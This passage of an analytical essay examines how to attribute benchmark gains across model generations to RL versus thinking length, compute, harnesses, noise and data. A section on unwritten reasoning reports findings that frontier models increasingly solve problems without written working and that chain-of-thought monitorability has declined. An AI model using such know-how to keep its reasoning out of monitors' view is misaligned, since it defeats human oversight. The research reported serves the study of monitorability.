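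Customers can usually choose a model's effort level, but several of the newest models no longer let them turn thinking off. GPT-6 Astra rejects the effort setting "none", and Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 reject requests to disable thinking. Outsiders therefore can't test these models with thinking on and off, as they could with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though they can still compare effort levels.

### What the missing text would show

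Suppose an old model solves a problem with 8,000 thinking tokens and its successor needs only 4,000. The new model may have found the right approach sooner, which would be an improvement in reasoning. It may have seen a similar problem in training and recalled the solution, in which case it wouldn't use fewer tokens on an unfamiliar problem. It may have stopped checking its work, and so may make more mistakes on other problems. Or it may have gone through the same steps in fewer words.

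These explanations credit different parts of training, or none. Someone with the full reasoning text could start to tell them apart by counting abandoned approaches, repeated checks and words per step, but the token count alone doesn't help because it is 4,000 in every case.

Summaries are a poor substitute for the full reasoning. Since a different model writes them, a change in their style or length between generations may come from the summariser. Anthropic intends its summaries to preserve the key ideas, so they probably omit repeated checks and dead ends first.

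Even the full reasoning text may explain less than it used to. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, covers how well a reader can tell from the model's reasoning what the model is doing. Astra did significantly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so the decline is not just due to Astra writing less.

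### Equal tokens, unequal compute

Token counts are also a poor measure of how much computation a model uses. To produce one token, a network performs about two arithmetic operations for each active parameter, meaning each parameter that it uses for that token. Ignoring the extra cost of handling long texts, the compute for an answer is roughly

compute ≈ 2 × N × k × m × n,

where N is the number of active parameters, k the number of times each token passes through the network, m the number of separate attempts, and n the number of tokens in each attempt. In an ordinary model, k is 1. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times for each token, so it can compute more without writing more. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is such a model.

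In a hypothetical example, two models have the same reported token count, but the service behind one of them, model Y, makes four attempts at each question and reports only the tokens of the attempt it returns.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reported thinking tokens | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Active parameters | 50 billion | 200 billion |
| Passes per token | 1 | 3 |
| Attempts | 1 | 4 |
| Operations | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ |

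Model Y uses 48 times as much compute. A comparison at equal token counts, like Ord's, would attribute the whole difference in the models' scores to training. That is fair for the larger network, which is part of the base model. The four attempts, however, are effectively extra thinking, and they use more compute on every question. The three passes per token are harder to classify, because they are part of the network's design but also add compute at every use.

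Whether a token count includes every attempt at an answer depends on the product. OpenAI offers a "pro" mode for its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models that performs more "model work" on each answer, adds up the tokens and bills them all at the normal rate. A total of 40,000 tokens could come from one long line of reasoning or from eight short ones, and these two approaches can help with different problems. OpenAI's existing Pro models keep their earlier behaviour and pricing, so token counts for two generations of "Pro" may not be comparable.

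Outsiders can sometimes estimate N from response times. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) presents a method that times open models with known designs and fits a formula linking time to the number and width of their layers. Given a closed model's response time and a separate estimate of its width, one can solve the formula for its number of layers and then estimate N. The formula fits models above about 3 billion parameters that follow the common design of Meta's Llama. The method would probably overestimate N for a looped model, which would take as long to run as a deeper network but have fewer parameters.

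The amount of text in a token can change too. If a new tokenizer packs the same text into 20% fewer tokens, reasoning that used to take 10,000 tokens takes 8,000, and the new model appears to reason less even though it writes the same words. Outsiders can correct for this by sending both models the same prompt and comparing the input token counts. The correction is approximate because mathematics and code may shrink by a different factor from ordinary prose.

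In tests with several rounds of messages, the token count also depends on how much of its earlier reasoning the model can still access. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 lost access to this reasoning by default when the user sent a new message, but GPT-5.6 models keep it. A newer model may therefore need fewer tokens just because it doesn't have to repeat earlier reasoning.

### Effort settings that change between releases

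Comparing two generations at the same effort setting does not keep the amount of thinking constant. Google let users of Gemini 2.5 set a thinking budget in tokens, then replaced it with named levels for Gemini 3. The default level was "high" for Gemini 3 Flash but "medium" for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A tester who left both models on their defaults would have run the newer one at a lower thinking level, and could have mistaken the effect for a weakness in its training.

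Anthropic defines its levels by behaviour. In Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, "high" means that Claude almost always thinks, while "medium" means that it thinks moderately and may skip thinking for simple questions. These descriptions can stay the same from one release to the next even if the number of tokens Claude uses at each level doubles or halves.

Even within one model, a label such as "low" may not fix the amount of thinking. In *thinkingLevel*, a June 2026 post on Google's developer forum, a programmer reported that Gemini used 63,853 thinking tokens on a 42-token prompt at the "low" level and then gave no answer. About 35 other requests over the same two days also used more than 60,000. This is one user's report and may reflect a fault, but a few such cases could noticeably raise a model's average token use on a small benchmark.

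The effort level recorded for a long agent run can also be misleading. On GPT-6 and later models, a program can change the effort level partway through a conversation, but OpenAI's response record keeps showing the level from the original request. A run labelled "low" could have been mostly at "high". Measured token counts are therefore better than effort labels for comparing generations, provided the counts are accurate.

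### Auditing the count from outside

Researchers have developed several checks on reported token counts, mainly to protect customers from overcharging. These checks also matter for attribution, since a wrong count would lead to crediting training for gains that came from longer thinking, or the reverse. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) defines token inflation as adding hidden tokens to raise the bill without necessarily improving the answer. Under this definition, the model can have actually generated the added tokens, so an accurate count may still overstate useful reasoning.

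*CoIn* (Sun, Wang et al., 2025) proposes an audit that does not require the developer to publish its reasoning text. The developer divides the reasoning into blocks and turns each block and token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It commits to these embeddings with a cryptographic code so that it can't change them later. An auditor samples some of the embeddings, checks them against the code, and uses two small neural networks to judge whether the tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer.

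In tests on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, the better of two versions of the audit caught 94.7% of cases on average when three fake tokens were added for every genuine one. When only 10% of the tokens were forged, the detection rate fell to about 40%. The check on tokens also wrongly rejected about 17% of genuine samples, and the check on blocks about 12%. The full audit combines many such checks, so these are not its overall error rates.

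Some of the false alarms may be genuine reasoning that contributes little to the result. Sun and colleagues gave the wrongly judged blocks to a language model, which also misjudged 36.7% of the genuine ones as unrelated to the answer. That would be about 4% of all genuine blocks.

CoIn works only if the developer cooperates with each audit. Wang, Sun and colleagues avoid this requirement by training small language models to predict the number of hidden tokens from the question and the answer. They count a prediction as correct if it is within 33% of the true number. Their best models were correct on about 88% of general questions but only roughly 60% in mathematics, programming and medicine. The general questions were easier partly because their reasoning varied less in length. About three fifths of the general questions took between 500 and 1,100 tokens, so always guessing 800 would have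 been correct about half the time.

Errors on individual questions partly cancel out, so the predicted total for the mathematics problems was within about 7% of the true one. That would be accurate enough to detect a twofold change in thinking between generations. But the predictor has to learn from examples of full reasoning that the developer supplies. If it has learned from the old model, it will predict that the new one thinks for just as long. An honest report that thinking had halved would then look like an error, so each generation would need new examples. Wang, Sun and colleagues also measured their error rates on output from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's output, where the true counts were available. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the method works as well on GPT or Claude.

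Token counts are easier to audit when the reasoning text is visible and the only doubt is how it was split into tokens, since the same text can be split in several ways. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test for this case, which keeps a running score that rises as evidence of misreporting builds up. The chance of falsely flagging an honest developer is at most 5%. In experiments with open models, the test caught misreporting within about 70 responses, but it can't be applied to hidden reasoning.

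Hoque and colleagues found that a developer trying to deceive the three audits could pass all of them. The average overstatement reached 1,469% for hidden reasoning under CoIn, and about 51% even when the full text was visible. All three audits are vulnerable because the developer controls the evidence. These results don't show that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google misreports its token counts. Differences in what a token represents are probably a bigger problem for attribution than fraud.

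### Reasoning that leaves no tokens

Even an exact token count would miss the reasoning that a model does without writing anything down. Before it produces a token, the network passes the text through many layers, and it can carry out several steps of a calculation in them. Pretraining encourages this, because when a text contains the result of a calculation, the model has to predict it without writing out the steps first.

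In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models can solve increasingly hard problems without written working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the changes they tracked came faster than they had anticipated.

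A separate test on a wider range of tasks supports the finding, but its estimate is uncertain because Astra solved nearly all of them. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the length of task that Astra can complete half the time without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and possibly anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. The same researchers, using data up to April 2026, had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

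Much of this ability seems to come from the base model. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that lower pretraining loss and some changes to the network's design improve a model's ability to reason without written steps. RL can instead make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. draganover likewise finds a strong correlation between loss and unwritten reasoning. A correlation across releases is weak evidence alone, but there is also a plausible mechanism. Extra passes through the network should help most on tasks that require many steps in sequence, and Astra's clearest improvements were on such tasks.

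A better base model can reduce the number of thinking tokens without reducing the amount of reasoning. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps of reasoning, and each written line uses 100 tokens. An old model that completes two steps per line needs 1,500 tokens, while a new one that completes six needs only 500. The token count falls by two thirds even though both models complete the same 30 steps. A regression across such models could even make it appear that thinking less raises scores, because the models with the best bases would also write the least.

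In the formula S = f(B, R, T, H, C), the thinking length T therefore depends partly on the base model B. Holding T at 1,500 tokens while improving the base would let the new model take 90 steps instead of 30. The better base would cause the gain, but it would do so by allowing more reasoning, just as longer thinking does. This is probably a minor problem for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, since their pretraining losses were almost the same. It matters much more for the models of 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall several times as fast.

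This adds another possible explanation for GPT-6 Astra's higher ECI score and lower token use than GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra does inside the network the reasoning that Sol had to write down, its shorter output may not have hurt its performance, and a better base model could explain both differences. Letting Astra write as much as Sol would show how much it could still gain from extra tokens, but not how much of Sol's written reasoning it now does internally.

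## Tools, harnesses and test conditions

A model can use its earlier reasoning later in a long task only if the harness keeps the text. This matters a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a harness adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3% in the standard one, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on the harness.

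### What a harness does

A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness to act on anything. In ARC-AGI-3, the harness sends the model the current screen (a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells), a list of legal actions and any record it has kept of earlier turns. The request does not include the rules or the goal. The model reasons and replies with an action, sometimes adding notes. The harness makes the move, gets the new screen and builds the next request. After many turns the record no longer fits in the model's input, so the harness has to delete or shorten part of it.

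The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on efficiency as well as success. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it. A model gets 100% only if it finishes every level in no more actions than the baseline. A model that forgets a rule and has to rediscover it loses points even if it eventually wins.

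OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to the loss of earlier reasoning and messages during the test. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only the moves and brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One retains the reasoning between actions, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens because it no longer had to work out the game again on every turn. Someone who saw only the scores and token counts might conclude that the model did better because it reasoned less.

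Code execution lets a model use programs for work it does badly in text. A model that plans a route in words may lose track of a wall, while a search program checks every path. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox for running code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols and to check its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no code interpreter.

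Even a small model can do well by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize in the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a small open model that plays this way, according to ARC Prize (2026). The team went on to win the competition with 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). That is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, though on a different set of games.

Retries raise a score when the harness can recognise a success. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. Feedback between attempts can help further. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed a system that refined Gemini 3 Pro's answers over repeated attempts at 54% on the older ARC-AGI-2, for about $30 a task. The best commercial model without such a system, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% for $2.20. The underlying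 models differ, so the retries may not explain the whole gap. Retries also use extra computation that may not appear in a token count.

Web search can give a model facts it never learned, and sometimes the test's answers. ARC Prize leaves search off because a query could leak unpublished games to the web.

A harness can also contain a strategy. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Schema, a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the moves so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13% and 38% for the same weights in two other harnesses. Retries contributed to the Schema score, because Zeng and colleagues took every game that scored below 80, reran it at a higher thinking setting, and kept the better result. The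 games are public, so harness designers can also fit their methods to them.

Strands Agents, which makes agent software, provides another case like Schema. It reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, while ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for the same model, though the two tests may have used different games.

### The same games in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize began publishing results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own features for managing context. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses at several thinking settings.

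| Thinking setting | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Raising reasoning effort from low to max adds 45 points in the Standard harness and less than one point in the Provider Adapter, so the measured benefit of longer thinking on this test depends almost entirely on the harness. In the Standard harness, the model loses its reasoning after each move and has to reconstruct its understanding of the game, which it probably does better with more tokens. In the Provider Adapter, scores are also near 100%, which leaves little room for any setting to help.

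Two posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) give the standard scores for the November models. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize on GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% without labeling the harness, but a score so far above 79% almost certainly comes from the Provider Adapter.

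| | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The adapter adds 30 points to Astra's score and 19 to Fable's, which reverses their order. Astra may gain more because it depends more on stored reasoning or because Fable is better at writing notes for itself, and these four scores fit either explanation.

The reversal could also be partly due to chance, because ARC Prize runs each test only once. In the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra's score varied by almost two points between thinking settings, in no consistent direction. Astra's 2.3-point lead over Fable in that harness is therefore weak evidence, and both models score close to the maximum. Fable's 8.7-point lead in the Standard harness is larger, but results there may be noisier. ARC Prize also lists a Standard run of GPT-6 Astra with thinking set to "none", a setting that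 the released model rejects. That run scored 35.2%, twice the score at "low". The evidence for an effect of the harness is much stronger, because the difference between harnesses is about 36 points or more at every setting in the table.

### How much of a gain remains in one harness

OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, 92 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol had scored two months earlier. But the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. On that harness, the gain is 55 points, or 60% of the 92-point difference.

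The listed score for Anthropic's models rose from 30.2% with Claude Opus 5 in July to 97.7% with Claude Fable 5.2 in November, a gain of 68 points. In the Standard harness, the gain was 49 points, or 72% of the listed gain.

The adapter added 37 points to Astra's score, but it might have added a different amount to Sol's, so the other 40% of OpenAI's gain can't simply be credited to the harness. ARC Prize lists no run of Sol with the adapter, but OpenAI's experiment on the public games allows a rough estimate. Similar settings tripled the score there, adding 25 points. If they had also tripled Sol's 7.8%, Sol would have scored about 23%, and Astra's gain with the adapter held fixed would be 77 points. If they had added 25 points, the gain would be 67. In both cases, Astra's advantage is larger with the adapter than in the Standard harness. Schema has the opposite effect, because it lifts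 Sol to 95% on the public games and leaves any successor at most five points to gain there.

ARC Prize's headline list also distorts the trend because it mixes harnesses. The best listed score jumped from 30% on 24 July to 99.95% on 2 September, when ARC Prize introduced the second harness. Scores known to come from the Standard harness rose more gradually, though still very fast, from 0.5% in March to 7.8% and then 30% in July, 63% in September and 79% in November. The adapter can also hide progress between models, as when GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra by 0.05 points with the adapter and by 7.6 points without it.

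Claims about speed can have the same problem. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with an updated version of Codex, completes tasks on the web-browsing benchmark Mind2Web 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the existing product. Both the model and the harness changed, and Sol would probably also have been faster with the updated Codex.

### Models trained for their harness

Holding the harness fixed can also be unfair to a new model, because developers now train models for particular harnesses. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately, keeps that reasoning in the conversation, and summarises the conversation when it grows too long. A harness that deletes the reasoning puts such a model in a situation it was not trained for.

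Suppose an old model scores 50 in both a common harness and its developer's own. A new model scores 58 in the common harness and 70 in the developer's, because RL trained it to use the developer's software. The gain is 8 points in the common harness and 20 in the developer's. The extra 12 points are a real result of RL, since the old model did no better in the developer's harness, but they appear only with that software, so testing both models in the common harness would miss them.

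ARC Prize's scores don't show whether models are becoming more dependent on the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25 points lower on the public games without its stored reasoning and summaries. At the same "max" setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 36 points lower on the unpublished games with the Standard harness. Astra lost more points, but Sol lost a larger share of the higher of its two scores, about two thirds compared with just over a third for Astra.

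ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a consistent way to compare models from different companies, and believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Its testing policy aims to give people and AI systems the same procedure, so that nobody benefits from extra information or strategy. OpenAI replies that a test always measures settings, prompts and software along with the model, and recommends testing with the settings customers use. There was also a disagreement about how neutral the harness was. According to The Decoder, it was about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

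OpenAI's position is stronger for customers, who will use the model with its memory intact, while ARC Prize's is stronger for comparisons between companies. The Standard score shouldn't be read as a measure of pure reasoning ability, though, because keeping good notes is also a skill, and one developer may train it more than another.

A gain between two of OpenAI's own models can be attributed without settling the dispute over fairness. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra can both retain reasoning and compact long conversations, so running both with the Provider Adapter would hold the harness fixed while letting each use these features. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is already at the ceiling, so measuring the whole gap would require a harder set of games.

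### Noise on small tests

Chance can't explain a gap of 55 points, but many claims about RL are based on gaps of five or ten points on AIME, which has only 30 questions a year. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made while generating an answer. On AIME 2024, the same model's scores varied by up to 15 points.

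Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, moved scores by up to 15 points. Changing a related sampling setting and running the test on a different computer cluster each moved them by up to 8. The researchers also ran two models in two evaluation programs. One model scored 26.6% in both, while the other scored 22.2% in the first and 17.7% in the second. The gap between the models was therefore 4.4 points in the first program and 8.9 in the second, though some of that difference may be chance because each score came from only three runs.

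Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published RL methods under uniform conditions, averaging ten runs on each year's AIME. Several methods started from R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The number after each ± is the standard deviation across runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, before further RL | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
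| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests, but the retest found no significant improvement. Of the methods that started from the same base model, the researchers judged only DeepScaleR's gains robust across benchmarks.

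RL produced clearer gains when it started from a base model. One method, Oat-Zero, raised Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, although Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. The study therefore doesn't show that RL fails in general. It covers small models and academic training runs, so it provides little evidence about the much larger RL stages at OpenAI or Anthropic.

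An RL gain can also nearly disappear when models get more attempts at each question. In a separate comparison on AIME 2024, DeepScaleR beat its starting model by 9 points with one attempt per question. When a question counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, the lead fell to 0.6 points with five attempts and 0.2 with ten. The lead of S1.1-7B, which learned from written solutions without RL, instead grew from 5.7 points to 13.5. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss from RL with up to ten attempts, in contrast to the later results of Cheng and colleagues with 1,024.

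Khatri and colleagues repeated RL runs and showed that training also adds noise. Testing one trained model repeatedly would not reveal that noise.

The size of the gap needed to show a difference between two models depends on the number of runs and on the claim being made. On a 30-question test, each question is worth 3.3 points. Suppose each model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, close to R1-Distill's. With *n* runs per model, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 5√(2/n) points. The gap should be at least 1.96 times that before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

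That threshold applies only to those 30 questions. A claim about competition mathematics in general must also allow for the possibility that the questions happened to suit one model. If the true difference between the models varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 25 points, the required gap becomes

1.96 × √(50/n + 25²/30).

| Runs per model | Gap needed on the same 30 questions | Gap needed for similar questions in general |
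|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 points | 17 points |
| 10 | 4.4 points | 10 points |
| 64 | 1.7 points | 9 points |

With one run per model, the newer model would have to solve five more questions than the older one. More runs make the result on the same questions much more precise, but they barely help support a claim that extends beyond them, which requires more questions.

DeepScaleR gained 8.3 points on AIME 2024. Single runs would not have made this gain convincing, but ten runs make it clear that the model improved on those questions. Its gain of 8 points on AIME 2025 makes it much more likely that it improved at competition mathematics more broadly. STILL-3's gain of 6 points on AIME 2024 also passes the threshold for those questions, but it gained only 1.7 points on AIME 2025.

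## Open-weight models whose training stages can be compared

Hochlehnert and colleagues could test DeepScaleR against its starting model because anyone can download both. When a developer publishes a model's weights from before and after a stage of training, outsiders can run both versions on the same questions, with the same harness and token limit. They can then measure f(B₁, R₀, T₁, H₁, C₁), the term in the earlier notation that is missing for GPT and Claude.

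An open-weight release includes the finished network and sometimes the base model. A fully open release adds the training data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Outsiders can compare checkpoints to measure how much a score rose during a training stage. With the data and code, they can repeat the stage with one component removed and see how much of the rise depended on that component.

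### Four RL gains from one base model

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known open-weight reasoning model, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports its scores at every stage. DeepSeek trained two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, from V3-Base, a pretrained network with 671 billion parameters. For R1-Zero, it applied RL directly to V3-Base for 10,400 steps. In each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems and received a reward for correct answers in the right format.

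R1's training had more stages. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand worked examples, adapted from R1-Zero's output, to make a checkpoint called Dev1. RL turned Dev1 into Dev2. DeepSeek then used Dev2 to generate solutions to many problems and kept about 600,000 good ones. It added 200,000 examples of other kinds, went back to V3-Base, and fine-tuned it on the whole set to make Dev3. A final round of RL turned Dev3 into R1.

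V3, the ordinary chat model DeepSeek released in December 2024, also comes from V3-Base, so there are at least four ways to calculate what RL added on AIME 2024.

| Comparison | Score before | Score after | Gain (points) | What the gain includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base to R1-Zero | 15.6% | 77.9% | 62.3 | RL and much longer answers |
| V3 to R1 | 39.2% | 79.8% | 40.6 | RL, longer answers and different worked examples |
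| Dev1 to Dev2 | 59.0% | 74.0% | 15.0 | RL after a few thousand examples |
| Dev3 to R1 | 78.1% | 79.8% | 1.7 | RL after 800,000 examples |

DeepSeek ran the tests for all four comparisons itself. Each comparison holds the pretrained network fixed but lets the length of thinking vary, up to a limit.

RL mattered more than the last row suggests. Dev3's weights had never been through RL, yet it scored 78.1% because it had learned from solutions that an RL-trained model wrote. Those 800,000 examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total, which is only 0.03% of the text used to pretrain V3-Base. This small amount of text was enough to transfer most of the benefit of RL to another set of weights. The final round of RL contributed more outside mathematics. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which rates answers to general requests, the score rose from 62.1% to 87.6%.

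R1-Zero's 62-point gain is hard to attribute for a different reason. Its answers grew steadily longer during training, and at step 8,200 DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Both the score and the answer length then jumped, and the training curve can't separate the effect of the higher limit from that of further RL.

DeepSeek did test one way of giving ordinary models more tokens. It sampled 64 answers to each AIME 2024 problem and took the most common one. GPT-4o rose from 9.3% to 13.4%, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 16.0% to 26.7%. Both remained far below R1's 79.8% on a single attempt. The Claude result partly fills a gap in the two analyses of the Sonnet models, neither of which had a score for the older model with many more tokens.

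R1's results on different kinds of task are better evidence that RL caused much of the improvement over V3. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering because the tests take a long time to run. R1 beat V3 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 4 on Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, but by 30 on LiveCodeBench, which uses competition-style programming problems like those in R1's training. The gains were largest where DeepSeek had applied the most RL. However, long reasoning probably also helps more on competition problems than on repairing software, so this pattern can't separate the effect of RL from that of longer answers.

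### When the earlier model already contains RL gains

V3 is not a clean baseline for R1, even though DeepSeek released it a month earlier, because V3 had already learned from an early version of R1 during post-training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this distillation "notably improves its reasoning performance". Epoch AI adds that DeepSeek had built the early R1 on an older model, V2.5.

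So RL had contributed to V3's 39.2% before R1 existed. If 12 of those points came from the earlier R1, 53 points of R1's score would depend on RL and longer answers, but comparing R1 with V3 would attribute only 41 points to them. V3 also contributed to R1's training. DeepSeek used V3 to tidy R1-Zero's reasoning for the first set of worked examples and to judge some of the solutions in the second set, and it reused part of V3's fine-tuning data for R1.

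V3-Base avoids this loop because the distillation took place after pretraining. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek pretrained it only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Those answers presumably came from non-reasoning models, because the pretraining data ended in July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out. DeepSeek thinks the large amount of reasoning in the mathematics and code it collected prepared V3-Base for RL.

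To check that RL can work without any text from reasoning models, DeepSeek applied it to Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024. After about 10,000 steps, the model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. RL can therefore produce a gain without such text, but this test doesn't measure how much the text adds when it is present.

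Another of DeepSeek's experiments suggests that learning from a stronger model's solutions can add a great deal. DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of RL and another, without RL, on the 800,000 examples from R1's development. The RL copy scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and the other scored 72.6%. Both started from the same network, so the difference comes from post-training. At this size, learning from the stronger model's solutions worked much better than RL.

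Base models pretrained since 2024 are more exposed to this problem. Reasoning models' output is now common on the web, and some developers deliberately add it to pretraining data. A base model trained on this output starts RL with a higher score, and comparing the stages counts the difference as a gain from pretraining. Suppose a new base model scores 45 before RL and 70 after, but would have scored only 25 before RL without the previous generation's solutions in its training data. Leaving out the new RL would lower the final score by 25 points, and leaving out RL from both generations would lower it by 45. A developer deciding whether to pay for another RL run needs the 25-point figure, while someone asking how much of the progress since 2024 depends on RL needs the 45-point figure.

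With each generation, reasoning text in the pretraining data can move more of the earlier gains from RL into the base model. Even perfect stage-by-stage scores for the newest model would then understate how much RL has contributed over the generations. Correcting for this would require removing the reasoning text from the pretraining data and training again, which requires access to the data.

### A release that includes its data

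Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), makes that possible. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, published with the data, code and checkpoints of every stage. Ai2 pretrained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-trained it on 100 billion tokens of selected text, and then trained it on long documents. To make the reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 fine-tuned the base model on worked reasoning, trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally applied RL. The paper reports gains at each of the three steps.

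Ai2 put reasoning text into the mid-training data to prepare the model for later stages. The base model therefore has the same problem as the hypothetical one above, but outsiders know which text caused it and can remove it. They could start from the checkpoint at the end of pretraining, repeat mid-training without that text, and apply the original post-training. The difference in the final scores would show how much the reasoning text contributed. One mid-training run of the 32-billion-parameter model used 512 processors for about a day and a half. At the $2 per processor-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, repeating it would cost at most about $37,000, plus the cost of repeating the post-training.

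Outsiders have already repeated stages of an earlier model in the series. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the mid-training and post-training of OLMo 2 with Ai2's code to make a "treated" model for comparison with a control. Its aim was to detect whether a text had been in the training data, but the same design would work for studying reasoning gains. Every model's predictions were measured on identical input, and scoring the treated and control models twice gave identical results. Small differences remained. For example, one RL stage of the treated model ran on processors with twice the memory of the others.

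Ai2 also trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model with RL directly from the base, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. It first removed RL problems that overlapped with the pretraining or mid-training data. Earlier RL experiments used base models whose data were secret, so nobody could rule out that the base had already been trained on the test questions. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which meaningless rewards raised scores as much as correct ones, and they link that result to test questions leaking into the training data.

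Olmo 3.1 Think comes closest to changing only the amount of RL. After releasing the original 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 processors. The base model, the worked examples and the answer pairs stayed the same, and performance improved. Longer RL may still have lengthened the model's answers, which anyone can check by running both versions.

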